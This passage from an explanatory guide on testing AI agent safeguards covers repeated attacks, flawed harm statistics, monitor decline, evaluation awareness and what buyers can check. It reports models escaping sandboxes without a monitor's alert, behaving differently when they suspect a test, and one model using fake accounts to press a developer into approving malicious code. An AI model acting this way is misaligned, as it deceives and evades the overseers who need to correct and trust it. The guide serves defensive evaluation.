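With *p* at exactly 0.1%, this gives 9.5%, which is more than Gray Swan found. Rounding could explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.4%. Or some targets may resist almost every attack while a few are much weaker, so repeated attempts on the resistant targets add few successes. Either way, a developer who reports only the first attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker by a factor of about 50.

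The shop can make repeated attacks harder by having the harness pass a conversation to a clerk after the message scan flags it twice. An attacker then can't make 100 attempts from one account with messages that the scan recognises. The red team should therefore test individual messages and also attack the whole shop over several days, opening new accounts as a fraudster would.

### Measuring harm in real use

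Anthropic compared sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, instead of using invented attacks. A grading model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode as containing serious unrequested harm. Anthropic describes this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, but the difference could arise in several ways even if auto mode prevented nothing.

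People chose their own mode, and someone about to change a live database may switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous. More serious harm would then occur in manual sessions even if both modes worked equally well. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may do less sensitive work than others.

The flagging is a bigger problem, because the two percentages are shares of flagged sessions and not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because a blocked command attracts attention even though it did no harm. With invented totals, the comparison could look like this:

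| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode has the lower percentage here but more harmful sessions. Anthropic hasn't published the real totals, so outsiders can't rule this out or calculate a confidence interval. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 in each, it would be about 6 sessions against 2, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

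Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty, but random grading mistakes are unlikely to have produced the difference. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions as seriously harmful in both groups, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a larger relative difference than the published one.

Grading mistakes that favour one group are more worrying, and they could plausibly favour auto mode. The auto mode classifier's usual mistake was to infer consent that the user hadn't given, and the grader had to make a similar judgement about what the user had asked for. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will mark some of auto mode's failures as requested by the user, and they won't be counted. Anthropic could check this by asking people to grade a random sample from both groups without telling them the mode. UK AISI took a related precaution when it used a model to search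 for cheating in its tests. It compared the model's findings with cases that people had identified by hand, and it reports the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

Even perfect grading would not fix the other problems, because users and safety systems had selected the sessions being graded. Anthropic could have learned more by switching the default mode for a random half of new users and counting harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

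Counts of blocked actions are weaker evidence than either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so Gusto could see the same figure even if no agent attempted anything dangerous.

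Searching all the records avoids selection bias, but the search can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised internet access covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

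Testing a search on known cases is sensible, and the shop could do the same by planting a few fake wrongful refunds in its records. But with so few cases, a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### Retesting after an upgrade

Test results apply to the specific model and safeguard versions tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every published prompt-injection test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A developer who retested only prompt injection would have missed this weakness.

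An unchanged monitor can also become less effective as the agents it monitors change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated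 actions. The researchers used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

Reading the agent's reasoning is less useful if the agent can do more without writing anything down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping a chosen subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on request, and the researchers don't report how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, the shop should rerun its monitoring tests whenever it changes the agent's model, even if the monitor stays the same.

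### Models that suspect a test

Tests of AI agents can be a poor guide to how the agents behave elsewhere, because a model may act differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. These results matter to ordinary customers too, because Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and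 Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In such a test, a model that behaved perfectly whenever this occurred to it and badly whenever it didn't would misbehave in only 4% of runs, and a developer might conclude that it was safe. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is like this, but a low rate of misbehaviour can't rule it out when the model so often suspects that it is being tested.

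A model can also suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tries to measure how often the model does act on it by having an investigator examine the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that suspicion of a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about the direction or size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because a 3.1% rate means something quite different if suspicion lowered it from 4% than if suspicion lowered it from 40%.

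A model's written output is a poor guide to what it has noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

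Researchers can test how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior by changing that suspicion directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of a test and less when researchers increased it. This suggests that ordinary tests make at least some models look safer than they are. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers, who often lack this access, need it.

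Without such an experiment, people can disagree about what an improvement means. In the UK institute's test last July, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Both the institute and Anthropic later found that newer models behaved better in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed the test.

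Suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model that excuses itself this way in a test could do the same with real customers, so developers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

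The shop can reduce the problem by making its tests look like ordinary work. It can reuse past customer messages, with the names changed, and avoid implausible details such as a folder called "secret passwords". It can also run the same cases with and without a line telling the agent that this is a test. If the agent refunds fewer doubtful claims when the line is present, its good behaviour depends partly on being told that it is being tested.

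None of this affects the boundary tests. When a script requests $50.01 from the payment service, the result doesn't depend on what a model suspects. Another advantage of enforcing limits outside the agent is that the shop can test them without guessing what the model believes.

### What outsiders can check

A shop that buys its agent from another company can't run all these tests itself and has to rely partly on what the company publishes. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by academic researchers, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. A developer may have run tests without reporting them, but then the buyer has nothing to check. An index entry that describes a sandbox is more helpful, but it shows only that the developer says it has one.

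Following official guidance does not guarantee that safeguards work either. Australia's cyber security centre led a group of national agencies in publishing advice on adopting agents, which includes starting with low-risk tasks and restricting what agents can access. Buyers can use this advice to question suppliers, but a supplier that follows it could still have a faulty egress filter.

ISO/IEC 42001 goes further because an independent auditor can certify an organisation against it. The standard, published in 2023, covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. A certificate is evidence that an auditor examined this system, but it doesn't certify that a particular agent is safe. The standard also sets no maximum miss rate for an action classifier, so a supplier could have an excellent procedure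 for reviewing incidents and still use a classifier that misses a third of dangerous actions.

A buyer can ask for more than the document:

| The supplier's claim | What a document can show | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs in a sandbox | A description of the design | Results of recent attempts to get out of the current version |
| A classifier reviews risky actions | A list of the actions it blocks | Miss and false-block rates, with the number of different cases |
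| Staff can stop the agent at any time | A rota and a written procedure | Times from recent drills, including any failures |
| Independent experts tested it | The experts' names | What they could access, which version they tested and who could edit the report |

The last row matters even with well-known testers. METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single document from Anthropic, and Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

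A developer that can veto a review has some control over which reviews the public sees. Reviews done under these terms can still be correct, and publishing the terms lets readers judge how independent the work was. METR expects future work to be done under different terms, since Anthropic has announced more access for independent evaluators.

Outside testing is also often voluntary. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a step it had never skipped before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A buyer of that version couldn't rely on the institute's tests of earlier and later versions. Safeguards change as quickly as models do. OpenAI had already released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results.

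A shop that gets no answers from the supplier can still run some of the tests if the supplier offers a trial account. It can plant canaries in the account, request a refund one cent over the limit, and time how long the agent takes to stop.
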